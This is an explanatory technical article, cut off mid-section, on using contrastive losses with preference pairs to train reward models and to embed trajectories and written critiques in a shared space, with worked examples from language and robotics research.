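# Contrastive learning on preference pairs for reward modelling: shared embeddings of trajectories and evaluations

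## Preference pairs, reward models and contrastive losses

A reward model is trained to score behaviour with a number. Developers build one when they can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it, as is usual with chatbot answers and many robot tasks. They collect human judgements, fit the reward model to them, then use its scores to train the policy, which is the system that acts. This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is a common step in training large language models.

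Most reward models first convert behaviour into a vector, a list of numbers, and then compute the score from that vector. Contrastive learning is a family of methods that train a model to move some vectors closer together and others further apart. With human preferences as the training signal, it can make a reward model's internal vectors useful for more than computing the score. It can also put behaviour and written comments on that behaviour into one shared vector space.

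### From a trajectory to a score

A trajectory is a record of the behaviour being judged. For a robot, it is a sequence of states and actions, often cut into short segments that a person can watch side by side. For a language model, it is a response to a prompt. An evaluation is any judgement about a trajectory, from a paragraph of criticism to a single label. The most common training data are preference pairs, each made up of two trajectories and a label saying which one a person preferred. The preferred trajectory is called "chosen" and the other "rejected". Developers ask for comparisons because people find it much easier to judge which of two trajectories is better than to give a real-valued score, as An, Lee and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*.

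The reward model consists of an encoder, which maps the trajectory to a vector called its embedding, and a score head, which maps the embedding to a number. In a language reward model, the encoder is usually a language model with its word-predicting layer removed, and the embedding is the internal state at the last token of the response. *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models* (Nath, Slack and colleagues, 2024) describes such a model, with either a single linear layer or a small neural network as the head. Robotics reward models have the same two parts under slightly different names. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026), an encoder embeds each state and action, and a "decoder" turns the result into a scalar reward.

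A reward model's linear head is much smaller than the network that produces its embeddings. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) studies a reward model with eight billion parameters, which produces embeddings with 4,096 coordinates. A linear head on these embeddings needs only 4,096 weights.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

To fit scores to comparisons, one needs a rule that converts two scores into a probability of preference. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, as the default for this purpose in RLHF. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two trajectories, then

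P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 2 gives 0.88, and a deficit of 2 gives 0.12. The Bradley-Terry loss for one preference pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the human's actual choice:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

In control tasks r is normally a sum of rewards over the steps of a segment.

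The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing. A high score therefore means that a trajectory is better than the alternatives in the data, not that it is good. Because each trajectory gets a single score, the model cannot represent a cyclic preference, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

### Cosine similarity, InfoNCE and temperature

Contrastive learning developed separately, mostly as a way to learn from images and audio without labels. It usually measures how alike two embeddings are by their cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. Cosine similarity depends only on the vectors' directions. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

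The most widely used contrastive loss is InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) introduced in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. It has the form of a multiple-choice question. There is an anchor, one positive example that belongs with it, and a set of negative examples that do not, and the model has to pick out the positive. The 2018 version scored each candidate with a learned bilinear form and had no temperature. The version now in common use, which Erol, Evren and colleagues (2026) set out in *When Softmax Fails at the Top*, takes the cosine similarity s and divides it by a temperature τ:

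loss = −log ( e^(s(anchor, positive)/τ) / Σ e^(s(anchor, candidate)/τ) ),

where the sum runs over the positive and all the negatives. The loss is small when the positive is much more similar to the anchor than any negative is.

The temperature τ controls how the contrastive loss divides its push among the negatives. In *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, Wang and Liu (2020) derived the gradients and found that each negative's share of the total push is proportional to e^(s/τ), where s is its similarity to the anchor. If two negatives have similarities of 0.8 and 0.6, the nearer one gets about 1.2 times the push of the other at a temperature of 1, and about 7.4 times at 0.1. As τ approaches zero, only the nearest negative is pushed, and as τ goes to infinity, all negatives are pushed equally. Wang and Liu argued that neither extreme is desirable. A very low temperature pushes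 apart examples that are similar for good reason, and in their image experiments a temperature of 0.2 kept related pictures in clusters that 0.07 tended to break up.

### With one negative, the two losses coincide

Suppose there is only one negative. Write s⁺ for the anchor's similarity to the positive and s⁻ for its similarity to the negative. InfoNCE becomes

loss = −log ( e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + e^(s⁻/τ)) ).

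Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(s⁺/τ) gives

loss = −log ( 1 / (1 + e^(−(s⁺ − s⁻)/τ)) ) = −log σ((s⁺ − s⁻)/τ).

If we define the reward of a trajectory as its similarity to the anchor divided by the temperature, r(x) = s(anchor, x)/τ, then the last expression becomes −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is exactly the Bradley-Terry loss.

The temperature controls how strongly a difference in similarity affects the preference probability. Suppose the chosen trajectory has similarity 0.8 to the anchor and the rejected one has 0.6. At temperature 1, the rewards differ by 0.2 and the preference probability is σ(0.2) = 0.55, close to chance. At temperature 0.1, the same embeddings give rewards of 8 and 6, and the probability is σ(2) = 0.88.

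Cosine similarities can differ by at most 2, so at temperature 1 the model can never assign a preference a probability above about 0.88. A cosine-based reward model therefore needs a temperature well below 1 to fit confident labels. A low temperature also concentrates training on the pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly. If the similarities in the example were swapped, the pair's gradient would be about 1.2 times as large as when it was ranked correctly at temperature 1, and about 7.4 times as large at 0.1. This extra weight is useful if the label is right but harmful if the annotator made a mistake.

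Several fields have independently found that the logistic loss on pairs is InfoNCE with one negative. *Self-supervised Contrastive Learning for Implicit Collaborative Filtering* (2024) shows this for a standard ranking loss in recommender systems. *Similarity search generalisation in contrastive learning with InfoNCE loss* (2026) writes the general loss as log(1 + Σ e^((s⁻ − s⁺)/τ)), which reduces to the logistic form when there is only one negative. Erol and colleagues start from a statistical model of choice among many options, in which the chooser's utility for each option is its similarity plus Gumbel-distributed noise. InfoNCE is the likelihood of the choice under this model, and Bradley-Terry is the two-option case. They think the noise assumption fits badly when similarities approach their upper limit of 1, as they do for the hardest negatives, and their correction brought consistent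 gains on five image benchmarks.

Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) give the closest treatment for reward modelling in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*. They embed each step of a robot's behaviour with a pretrained encoder, average the steps to embed a segment, and look for one vector z that points towards the preferred segments. The ordinary preference loss becomes a contrastive loss with z as the anchor if the reward is linear in the embedding and the embedding's coordinates are uncorrelated and equally scaled across the data. The condition on the coordinates holds only approximately in practice. Where it fails, the loss is still a Bradley-Terry loss, but it replaces the plain dot product with one that stretches some directions and shrinks others.

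An ordinary reward model with a linear head is already contrastive in a limited sense. Its score is the dot product of the embedding with the head's weight vector, so the weight vector acts as a single anchor shared by every pair in the dataset. The loss pushes each chosen embedding along that vector and each rejected embedding the opposite way. In a 4,096-dimensional space, it puts no direct pressure on the 4,095 directions orthogonal to the weight vector. Contrastive training in the fuller sense uses many anchors, often other trajectories or pieces of text, so its loss acts directly on many directions.

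### Three things called "contrastive"

Authors use the word for practices that share the logistic formula and not much else.

Some papers call a loss contrastive only because it compares the scalar rewards of two trajectories. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) uses the name "Bradley-Terry Pairwise Contrastive IRL" (inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour) for a method that fits a linear reward so that expert trajectories score higher than poor ones. The method fixes its features beforehand and trains no embedding.

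Others compare log-probabilities and do without a separate reward model. The best-known example is direct preference optimisation (DPO, 2023), which trains a language model directly on preference pairs. In place of a reward, it uses the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the model and its probability under a frozen reference copy. Contrastive preference learning does something similar for segments of control behaviour. *STAIF* (2026) uses DPO's log-ratio as the similarity in InfoNCE and got better results with several negatives than with one. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) uses the average log-probability per token and contrasts correct solutions with incorrect ones to the same question. In the method of An and colleagues, which also belongs to this group, the anchor is the policy itself and similarity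 means how close the policy's actions come to the recorded ones. They found that, because of the indifference to absolute level described above, a policy could drift away from both segments at the same rate without penalty, so they gave the distance to the rejected segment a smaller weight.

The third meaning, and the subject from here on, is shaping the embeddings themselves. The loss acts on the vectors, and a score can be computed from them during or after training. For example, Nath and colleagues add a contrastive loss on internal states to the usual preference loss and train on the sum.

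The training data in this third group come in two kinds, which are easy to confuse because both are called "pairs". An aligned pair joins two things that belong together, such as an image and its caption. CLIP, the system introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), is trained to predict which caption goes with which image. In reward modelling, the equivalent pair is a trajectory and its critique, as in critique-matching models. The behaviour in an aligned pair need not be good. A terrible answer and an accurate, scathing review of it match perfectly and should lie close together in the embedding space. High similarity means that the text fits the behaviour, so getting a reward still requires choosing a text that describes the desired behaviour.

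A preference pair consists of two trajectories, one better than the other. It gives a direction from worse to better but no obvious anchor, and simply pushing the two apart discards the direction. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025) met this problem in *CLARIFY*, a method for robot control. One of their losses separates segments that annotators could tell apart and draws together those they could not. It ignores which segment won, and they warn that on its own it can collapse ambiguous segments onto a single point. They added a second loss that compares two preference pairs at a time and places winners nearer to winners and losers nearer to losers. Preference pairs also differ from CLIP-style training in their negatives. In CLIP-style training, these are mostly unrelated items from the same batch, whereas a rejected response usually answers the same prompt as the chosen one and may differ from it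 in a single sentence.

### Why keep the vector

Reinforcement learning needs only a number, but one reason to keep the reward model's embedding as well is that the score head discards information. Li, Fu and Guo (2026), in *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation*, show cases where an existing reward model gives nearly the same score to a good and a bad response although their embeddings are well apart. They smoothed the scores among responses with similar embeddings and trained language models on the smoothed scores. This improved results by up to 6.3 points on Arena-Hard and 8.27 on AlpacaEval 2.0, two tests of open-ended answering. Smoothing among responses with similar scores had almost no effect, and shuffling the embeddings among the responses gave worse results than no smoothing. So the benefit came from the geometry of the embeddings, in a reward model to which they had added no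 contrastive loss.

Embeddings can also be reused for a new criterion by changing the reference vector, or for a new user by changing the weights. Nath and colleagues averaged the embeddings of 20 responses that annotators had rated highly for helpfulness, correctness, coherence and complexity, and steered a language model towards that average. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) trains one embedding for everybody and fits a small weight vector to each new person. About 30 comparisons were enough to fit the weights, but most of the raters were synthetic, with likes and dislikes built from 13 computable text features.

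Eldagla and colleagues fitted a common direction and individual deviations to two large datasets of human preferences. In one dataset, removing the deviations changed accuracy on new comparisons by −0.0007, with an uncertainty of 0.0019. The deviations gave no reliable benefit in the other dataset either. The same method did recover individual tastes that they had planted in artificial data, so it can detect strong differences. The human data may still contain weaker differences, or differences that these embeddings encode in another form. So far, the evidence better supports reuse across users as an engineering technique than as a finding about people.

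A more practical advantage of embeddings is that they can be used to score partial trajectories. The Bradley-Terry loss normally applies to finished responses, so it does not directly train the scores of unfinished ones. An embedding exists at every token and can be compared with a reference vector at any point. Nath and colleagues did this with solutions to mathematics problems and dropped those whose similarity to the average embedding of correct solutions fell below zero. On the MATH benchmark, this would have saved about 55 per cent of the generated tokens, and majority-vote accuracy rose from 55.6 to 59.6 per cent when only the remaining solutions were counted.

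The last reason is that an auditor can compare a direction in embedding space with directions that represent known concepts to see what the model rewards, which a single score such as 3.1 doesn't allow. Eldagla and colleagues also tried this, but their concept directions shifted depending on which language model wrote the example texts, and the shifts were larger than the alignments they were trying to measure.

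## Placing trajectories and written evaluations in one space

A comment such as "this drags in the middle" tells a developer more than a preference label does, but a reward model needs it in numerical form. One solution is to add a text encoder and train it together with the trajectory encoder so that comments and trajectories share one vector space. The developer then has to decide whether a comment's embedding represents a point close to the trajectories the comment fits or a direction from trajectories with less of some quality to trajectories with more of it. The two options require different training data and different ways of computing the reward.

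### A critique as a point

In *Cut the CARP*, Matiana, Smith and colleagues (2021) represented critiques as points in an embedding space to judge fiction. In their model, CARP (Contrastive Authoring and Reviewing Pairing), the trajectories are story passages and the evaluations are readers' critiques of those passages. The dataset contains 1,378,696 passage-critique pairs from more than 80,000 unpublished stories.

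Critiques often quote the text they discuss, so a model could find the right pair by matching repeated words, without learning anything about writing. To prevent this, Matiana and colleagues looked for phrases of four or more words that a critique shared with its passage and replaced them with a quotation marker. They also replaced names with numbered stand-ins, because a character's name in a critique would also reveal the match.

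CARP has two text encoders, one for passages and one for critiques. Both start from RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, and output embeddings with 2,048 coordinates. Training uses batches of 2,048 passage-critique pairs. Each passage acts as an anchor, with its own critique as the positive and the other 2,047 critiques as negatives, and each critique acts as an anchor for the passages in the same way. This applies the InfoNCE loss in both directions, as in CLIP.

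To get a reward, the developer picks a critique, such as "This is really exciting", and measures a passage's cosine similarity to it. The result depends on the wording, so Matiana and colleagues had another language model paraphrase the critique four ways and averaged the similarities. Editors in the dataset put smiley faces on passages they liked, so similarity to a smiley face also works as a rough approval score.

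An automatic classifier rated only 32 per cent of the critiques as positive, and the negative ones were on average twice as long. The space therefore probably distinguishes faults more finely than merits, which is a drawback for a method that needs a text describing the desired behaviour.

On 1,000 held-out pairs, the largest CARP model (715 million parameters) matched passages to their own critiques with 17.6 per cent accuracy, and the smallest (58 million) with 14.2 per cent. Guessing would score 0.1 per cent if the model chose among all 1,000 critiques. So the embeddings contain a good deal of information about which critique belongs to which passage, although the model's top choice is usually wrong.

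Matiana and colleagues tested CARP against human judgement using seven stories and nine candidate reviews, including "This kind of drags on" and "Could use more visual imagery". Each of 200 participants read three of the stories and chose the reviews that applied, 3.2 on average. For each story, the researchers converted the votes into one distribution over the nine reviews and CARP's similarities into another, then compared the two. For the largest model, the cosine similarity between the distributions reached 0.9 on some stories. CARP matched the votes more closely than three versions of GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter language model, including one they had fine-tuned on the same critiques.

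This test produced only seven data points per model, on stories that the researchers' colleagues supplied, although with about 86 readers per story the votes are fairly precise. The nine reviews cover only broad qualities such as pace, length, mood and the ending. The paper describes feeding vote counts into a softmax, which would give a review about 148 times the weight of one with five fewer votes. Almost all of the human distribution would then fall on the most popular review, and the comparison would mostly measure whether CARP identified that review.

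### What similarity to a critique measures

Che and Eysenbach (2025), in *The "Law" of the Unconscious Contrastive Learner*, use a probabilistic reading of contrastive training that makes CARP's scores easier to interpret. With enough data and a good fit, the similarity score f between a trajectory and a text satisfies

e^f ∝ p(text | trajectory) / p(text).

The numerator is the probability of this text given this trajectory, and the denominator is how common the text is overall. Che and Eysenbach call the relation an assumption because it may not hold when data is limited.

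Suppose "you can cut this" makes up 5 per cent of all critiques and 10 per cent of critiques of a certain passage, a ratio of 2. Suppose also that a remark about a particular continuity error makes up 0.001 per cent of all critiques and 1 per cent of critiques of this passage, a ratio of 1,000. A reader of the passage is ten times as likely to write the first remark, but the second has a much higher similarity to the passage.

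The denominator matters when comparing several critiques of one passage, as the human test did, but not when a developer scores many passages against one fixed critique, because it is then the same for every passage. Participants in the test voted for critiques that applied to the passage, while the similarity is higher for critiques that apply to that passage more than to most others. In both uses, a high score means only that the passage fits the critique.

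### A comment as a direction

Many useful comments are comparative. "Move faster" does not describe a trajectory so much as a change to one. Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, built a shared space for comments of this kind. Each training example consists of two robot trajectories, A and B, and a comment describing how B differs from A. A neural network embeds the trajectories as φ_A and φ_B, and the pretrained language model T5 embeds the comment as ψ. The alignment loss is

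L_align = −log σ( ψ · (φ_B − φ_A) ).

The loss is small when the difference between the trajectory embeddings, φ_B − φ_A, points in the same direction as the comment's embedding, ψ. Since ψ · (φ_B − φ_A) equals ψ · φ_B − ψ · φ_A, this is the Bradley-Terry loss with ψ in place of the score head's weight vector. The embedding of "move faster" therefore acts as a reward model for speed, and that of "move higher" as one for height.

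On its own, the alignment loss would keep falling as the vectors grew longer. A second loss limits their length:

L_norm = a · ( max(‖φ_A‖ − 1, 0) + max(‖φ_B‖ − 1, 0) ) + b · (‖ψ‖ − 1)².

The regularisation term penalises trajectory embeddings longer than 1 and pulls comment embeddings towards length 1. The weights a and b set the strength of each part. If the embeddings stay within these limits, the dot product in the alignment loss cannot exceed 2, and the probability cannot exceed 0.88. A cosine-based reward at temperature 1 has the same maximum probability.

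Yang and colleagues tested the space in two robot simulators, using a cube-lifting task in Robosuite and a button-pressing task in Meta-World. They counted a test example as correct if ψ · (φ_B − φ_A) was positive, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. Accuracy was 84.9 per cent in Robosuite and 82.9 per cent in Meta-World. It fell to 76 and 73 per cent when they froze T5 and trained only the trajectory encoder, so the higher accuracy depended on adjusting the language embeddings as well.

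The test sentences were new but described the same features as the training sentences, five in Robosuite and three in Meta-World. GPT-3.5 had expanded short lists of phrases about these features into about 650 sentences for each simulator. The accuracy therefore shows that the space works for new wordings, but not whether it works for comments about something absent from the training data. Yang and colleagues list unfamiliar objects as a limitation.

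### A worked example

Let the first coordinate of the space stand for speed and the second for distance from a hot pan. Trajectory A is slow and fairly close to the pan, with φ_A = (0.1, 0.2). Trajectory B is faster and slightly farther away, with φ_B = (0.6, 0.3). The difference φ_B − φ_A is (0.5, 0.1). Three possible comments on the step from A to B give these results:

| Comment | ψ | ψ · (φ_B − φ_A) | Probability | Alignment loss |
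|---|---|---|---|---|
| "move faster" | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| "move farther from the pan" | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| "move slower" | (−1, 0) | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.97 |

A model that matches critiques, like CARP, would place "move faster" near A, because people say it about slow trajectories. In the directional space, the comment's embedding points away from A and towards B. A developer who used an embedding from one kind of model as if it came from the other would reward the opposite of what the speaker asked for.

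Suppose a user watches A and says "move faster". Yang and colleagues add the comment's embedding to the trajectory's and get φ_A + ψ = (1.1, 0.2), the embedding of an imagined improved trajectory that no robot has performed. This vector has length 1.12, which puts it outside the region where the norm loss keeps the embeddings of real trajectories. The reward model, a neural network r that takes embeddings as input, still has to score it.

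Two losses train this network. The explicit loss, −log σ( r(φ_A + ψ) − r(φ_A) ), trains it to score the imagined trajectory higher than the one the user watched. The implicit loss averages −log σ( r(φ_A + ψ) − r(φ_A + ψ′) ) over other comments sampled from a stored list, where ψ′ is the embedding of each sampled comment. Because the user could have made one of these other comments, the trajectory with the requested change should score higher than the same trajectory with some other change.

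For example, with a linear reward, r(φ) = w₁ · speed + w₂ · distance, the explicit loss pushes w₁ above zero. If the other available comments are "slower", "farther from the pan" and "closer to the pan", the implicit loss also pushes w₁ above both w₂ and −w₂. Together, the losses favour weights with w₁ > |w₂|, meaning that speed matters more than distance. These weights cover a quarter of all possible directions for w. If the user had only said that B was better than A, 0.5w₁ + 0.1w₂ would have to be positive, which leaves half of the directions. The comment therefore gives two bits of information in this example, while a preference label can give at most one.

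The extra information depends on the assumption that people comment on the feature that matters most to them. Suppose a user's true weights for speed and distance are (0.6, 0.8), and their ideal trajectory also lies at (0.6, 0.8). They watch a trajectory at (0.1, 0.9), which is already far enough from the pan but much too slow, so the natural comment is "move faster". The implicit loss then wrongly favours weights that put speed above distance. With a linear reward, the trajectory that the user watched cancels out of both losses, so neither can correct the error. A neural network can learn that extra distance stops helping beyond some point, but it needs more comments. In simulation, the combined loss still did better than either part alone, even though the simulated users chose their comments according to how far the robot was from their ideal.

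Ten people then tried the method on a real robot arm that had to pick up a spoon while avoiding a pan. Each of them answered 20 queries with comments and 20 with comparisons, and half of them started with comments. The average survey score was 23.9 per cent higher for comments. Answering a query with a comment also took 11.3 per cent less time, including typing, because users had to watch only one trajectory instead of two. Nine of the ten were satisfied with the time efficiency of comments and only one with that of comparisons, although more people found comparisons convenient (eight, versus six for comments). These are good results for a small study that relied on users' own ratings. However, they don't account for the preparation, in which Yang and colleagues collected 321 trajectories and paired them with 496 sentences.

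### Both readings on the same data

*DecisionNCE* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) trained both kinds of space on the same videos of people working in kitchens, each with a short instruction such as "open microwave". In one variant, the instruction is a point, and the reward for a video segment is the increase in similarity to that point from the segment's first image to its last. In the other, the instruction is a direction, and the reward is the cosine similarity between the instruction and the change in image embedding from the first image to the last. Both variants use a contrastive loss that compares the segment matching the instruction with segments from other videos in the batch. The direction here runs from the start to the end of one trajectory, whereas in the comparative method it runs from one trajectory to another.

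Li and colleagues used the rewards to plan actions in a simulated kitchen without further training. The directional variant succeeded in 12.2 per cent of attempts and the point variant in 10.1 per cent, compared with 5.4 per cent for LIV, an earlier robotics encoder, and 1.6 per cent for CLIP. With success rates this low, the gap between the two variants is weak evidence for preferring the directional one. Both variants failed to distinguish "turn on" from "turn off" for appliances such as a heater, because the hand makes almost the same movement for each.

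*LaGEA* (2025), a method for robot manipulation, combines the two readings. It embeds written feedback from a vision-language model as a point, then rewards the robot at each step for the change in its similarity to that point.

### Describing a difference without endorsing it

Suppose a robot is carrying a full bowl of soup, and the person waiting for it prefers trajectory A to the faster trajectory B. A labeller who compares the two accurately records the difference as "move faster". The alignment loss correctly aligns this comment with φ_B − φ_A, even though that vector points from the preferred trajectory to the less preferred one.

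Yang and colleagues state that their training comments describe differences and need not match anyone's preferences. Alignment trains the embedding space to represent what the words mean. The reward is introduced only at the next stage, when a user says "move faster" as a request and the explicit loss treats it as one. The phrase has the same embedding at both stages, so the vector does not record whether the speaker was describing or requesting. A developer who collects comments from old logs therefore needs to know which were requests. Otherwise the reward model will learn to favour speed from people who were only describing it.

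With CARP, the developer endorses a critique by picking it as the target. Even then, it may be unclear from the text whether the critique is praise or a complaint. One of the nine reviews in the human test, "This is really depressing", would be a complaint about a children's story but may be praise for a tragedy.

In *LaGEA*, feedback has more influence on the reward when its embedding is similar to that of the task instruction. This filters out irrelevant feedback, but relevant feedback can still describe a failure. For example, "The gripper missed the handle" has much in common with "grasp the handle", but the reward should not encourage the robot to miss.

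A safer arrangement is to collect a preference label and a comment together. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, ask which trajectory is better and why. They embed the task description as θ and the reason as ψ, and the reward of a trajectory with embedding φ is φ · θ. They then split φ into a part that lies along ψ and a part perpendicular to it. The part along ψ contributes

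r_reason = (φ · ψ)(ψ · θ) / ‖ψ‖²

to the reward. One Bradley-Terry loss requires this contribution alone to explain the label. In the stricter of their two versions, another loss makes the perpendicular part contribute equally to both trajectories, so that it cannot explain the label. Replacing ψ with −ψ leaves the formula unchanged. The reason only picks out an axis, and the label determines which trajectory should score higher on it.

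They tested this on simulated scenes with a large and a small cube, where the robot had to handle the large one. In the training scenes for the picking task, the large cube was always red, so a reward model could succeed by favouring red. The test scenes swapped the colours. The table gives the accuracy of models trained on two tasks when tested on picking with the colours swapped.

| Training method | From object states | From camera images |
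|---|---|---|
| Preference labels only | 60.0% | 16.7% |
| Labels plus a separate loss on φ · ψ | 62.0% | 29.0% |
| Labels plus the split along ψ (strict version) | 82.0% | 70.7% |

The method in the middle row is the closest to plain alignment. It teaches the embedding to represent the stated reason but lets the reward depend on colour as well, and it helped little. The full method also worked when only some labels came with reasons. With reasons for a quarter of the pairs, it still reached 78.3 per cent accuracy on the state-based picking task. With four training tasks and object states, however, the strict version did slightly worse on swapped-colour pulling than training on labels alone. All the labels and reasons in these tests were synthetic, and real people may give vague or wrong reasons.

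### When a mismatched critique is a false negative

Contrastive training treats every critique in the batch except the trajectory's own as a negative, but some of the others would fit the trajectory just as well. These are false negatives, and pushing them away from the trajectory wrongly teaches the model that they don't fit. The natural test for a false negative is whether a careful reader would accept the critique as a fair comment on the trajectory, even though it was written about something else.

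By this test, CARP's data must contain many false negatives. Matiana and colleagues printed seven critiques generated by a GPT-J model they fine-tuned on the dataset. Three of them, for passages about a drive to the beach, a winter hike and a rainy walk in the park, begin with an instruction to cut the quoted text. If such critiques are common, low matching accuracy is unsurprising. If five of the other 999 held-out critiques fit a passage as well as its own does, even an ideal judge would pick the original only one time in six.

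Other fields have the same difficulty. In radiology, the same finding can appear in many patients' scans, and *MedProbCLIP* (2026) points out that a dataset allowing only one correct report per image will contain many false negatives. *Incremental False Negative Detection for Contrastive Learning* (2021) notes that false negatives become harder to avoid as batches grow. In the kitchen videos, Li and colleagues found that their method treated "open microwave" and "open the microwave" as different instructions, so a video of one was used as a negative example for the other. They left the data unchanged and reported that training was robust to such noise.

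The probability ratio above helps explain why training can work despite false negatives. Random sampling draws negatives in proportion to p(text), so a common critique often appears as a negative, but it also often appears as a positive for the passages it was written about. With unlimited data, these opposing effects balance at the correct ratio, and false negatives only lower the accuracy that a perfect model could reach. But real datasets usually contain one or two critiques per passage, and a large encoder can memorise that a critique belongs only to its own passage.

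Choosing difficult negatives increases the risk of false negatives, which are correct answers treated as wrong. A critique very similar to the right one may be a useful hard negative or a second correct answer. *Your Negative May not Be True Negative* (2023) criticises image-text matching methods, which retrieve texts for images and images for texts, for selecting the hardest negatives without allowing for this possibility. A low temperature has a similar effect because training then mainly pushes away the nearest negatives, which are the most likely to be false.

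The simplest remedy is to detect false negatives and leave them out of the sum in the loss, as *Boosting Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning with False Negative Cancellation* (2020) does for images. *SentZero* (2026), a system for chest X-rays, checks whether a sentence from one patient's report also appears in an expanded set of texts for another patient's image. If the sentence appears there, the system keeps the main loss unchanged and adds a second that draws the sentence towards the most relevant regions of that image. The equivalent for stories would be to draw the comment "this drags" towards the paragraphs that drag.

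Comparing the text of critiques can show that "too slow" and "this drags" mean the same thing, but it cannot reveal flaws that no reviewer mentioned. If a reviewer complained only about a passage's pace, a judge would have to read the passage to find that it also lacks visual imagery. Filtering by text similarity can also remove the wrong examples. "Move faster" and "move slower" are worded similarly, and a filter that dropped the second as a near-duplicate would remove the negative example that teaches the difference.

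Paraphrases do much less harm in the implicit loss for comparative comments. If the user says "move faster" and the loss samples "speed up" as the alternative, the two imagined trajectories have almost the same embedding, so their effects on the reward network nearly cancel. This holds only if the language encoder has learned that the phrases are equivalent.

### Choosing which trajectory to show

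Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, extended the comparative method by selecting the trajectories on which users comment. The earlier version showed them at random. The new one picks the trajectory τ that maximises

H(comment | τ) − E_w[ H(comment | τ, w) ],

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and the average runs over the reward weights w that the user might have. The first term is large when the system cannot predict the comment. The second is small when a user with any given weights would know what to say. The best trajectory is one on which different users would confidently say different things. In the example with the pan, a very slow trajectory at a comfortable distance is a poor choice, because almost everyone would say "move faster". A trajectory that is both slow and close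 to the pan reveals which fault bothers the user more.

The calculation requires a model of what people say. Hirota and colleagues assume that a comment becomes more likely the better it aligns with the difference between the user's ideal trajectory and the one shown. For the user with weights (0.6, 0.8) who watched a trajectory at (0.1, 0.9), that difference is (0.5, −0.1), so the model correctly predicts "move faster", which the implicit loss gets wrong. The improvement applies only to choosing queries, since the reward network still trains on the explicit and implicit losses.

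In both simulators, the reward model's predictions improved faster with selected queries than with random ones, and random comments did better than random comparisons. Two alternatives that estimated uncertainty from several reward models predicted preferences less well, but were about as good at finding the best trajectory in Robosuite. In a study with a real robot, selecting the queries raised average subjective scores by 8.31 per cent, a smaller gain than the 23.9 per cent from replacing comparisons with comments. Both figures come from groups of only ten people.

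A system can also learn from comments and choose queries without a shared space. Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein (2024) use a large language model to represent which preference functions are plausible given a user's comments and rankings, and their system selects its own queries.

### Embeddings as a first labeller

By 2026, researchers had also begun to use shared embeddings to reduce the number of judgements people have to make. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called ROVED, which starts from a pretrained encoder for images and text and uses the point reading. ROVED computes the cosine similarity between each camera image in a segment of robot behaviour and a task description such as "open the door", then adds up the similarities over the segment. In each preference pair, the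 segment with the higher total is the chosen one. A separate reward model then trains on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.

Many of the automatic labels are wrong, so ROVED compares each one with the reward model's own prediction. If the two roughly agree, it keeps the label. If the reward model gives the label a probability below one in a thousand, ROVED reverses it. It treats the pairs in between as uncertain and sends some of them to an "oracle", which can be a person or a large vision-language model. The oracle's answers train the reward model and adjust two small layers on top of the encoder. If the reward model is confidently wrong, ROVED will reverse correct labels, and those pairs never reach the oracle.

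On eight Meta-World tasks, ROVED matched or outperformed PEBBLE, a standard method that relies on oracle labels alone, while using 50 to 80 per cent fewer of those labels. Ghosh and colleagues also trained robots on similarity scores alone, from either LIV or DecisionNCE, but neither achieved meaningful success. The scores tended to rise as the robot approached its goal, but they were too noisy for precise movements. When the researchers kept the encoder fixed instead of correcting it during training, success rates rose at first and then dropped as the robot's behaviour changed.

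An encoder adapted to one task also reduced the number of labels needed for the next. After learning to open a door, ROVED needed 2,500 oracle labels to learn to open a drawer as well as PEBBLE did with 25,000. Ghosh and colleagues tested this on only two pairs of closely related tasks, and the reduction was at least 75 per cent in both.

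## Learning trajectory embeddings from preference labels in control tasks

A preference label records which of two trajectories a person preferred but, unlike a written comment, doesn't describe how they differ. To train an embedding on labels alone, a developer has to decide what the chosen trajectory should move towards, which could be an imagined ideal or the chosen trajectories from other pairs. Three methods for robot control, published between 2023 and 2025, make this choice differently, though all three learn from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. The choice matters when labels are wrong or when some pairs are better than others overall.

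### An imagined ideal as the anchor

Kang, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reward*, introduced OPPO (offline preference-guided policy optimisation). OPPO adds one learned vector, z*, to the embedding space. It stands for a trajectory that people would prefer to everything in the data. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the chosen and rejected trajectories, the preference loss is

L = max( ‖z* − z⁺‖ − ‖z* − z⁻‖ + m, 0 ).

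This is a triplet loss. It is zero when the chosen trajectory is closer to z* than the rejected one by at least the margin m, which Kang and colleagues set to 1. If the chosen trajectory is at distance 5 from z* and the rejected one is at 5.4, the loss is 0.6, and training moves z* and the chosen embedding closer together and z* and the rejected embedding further apart.

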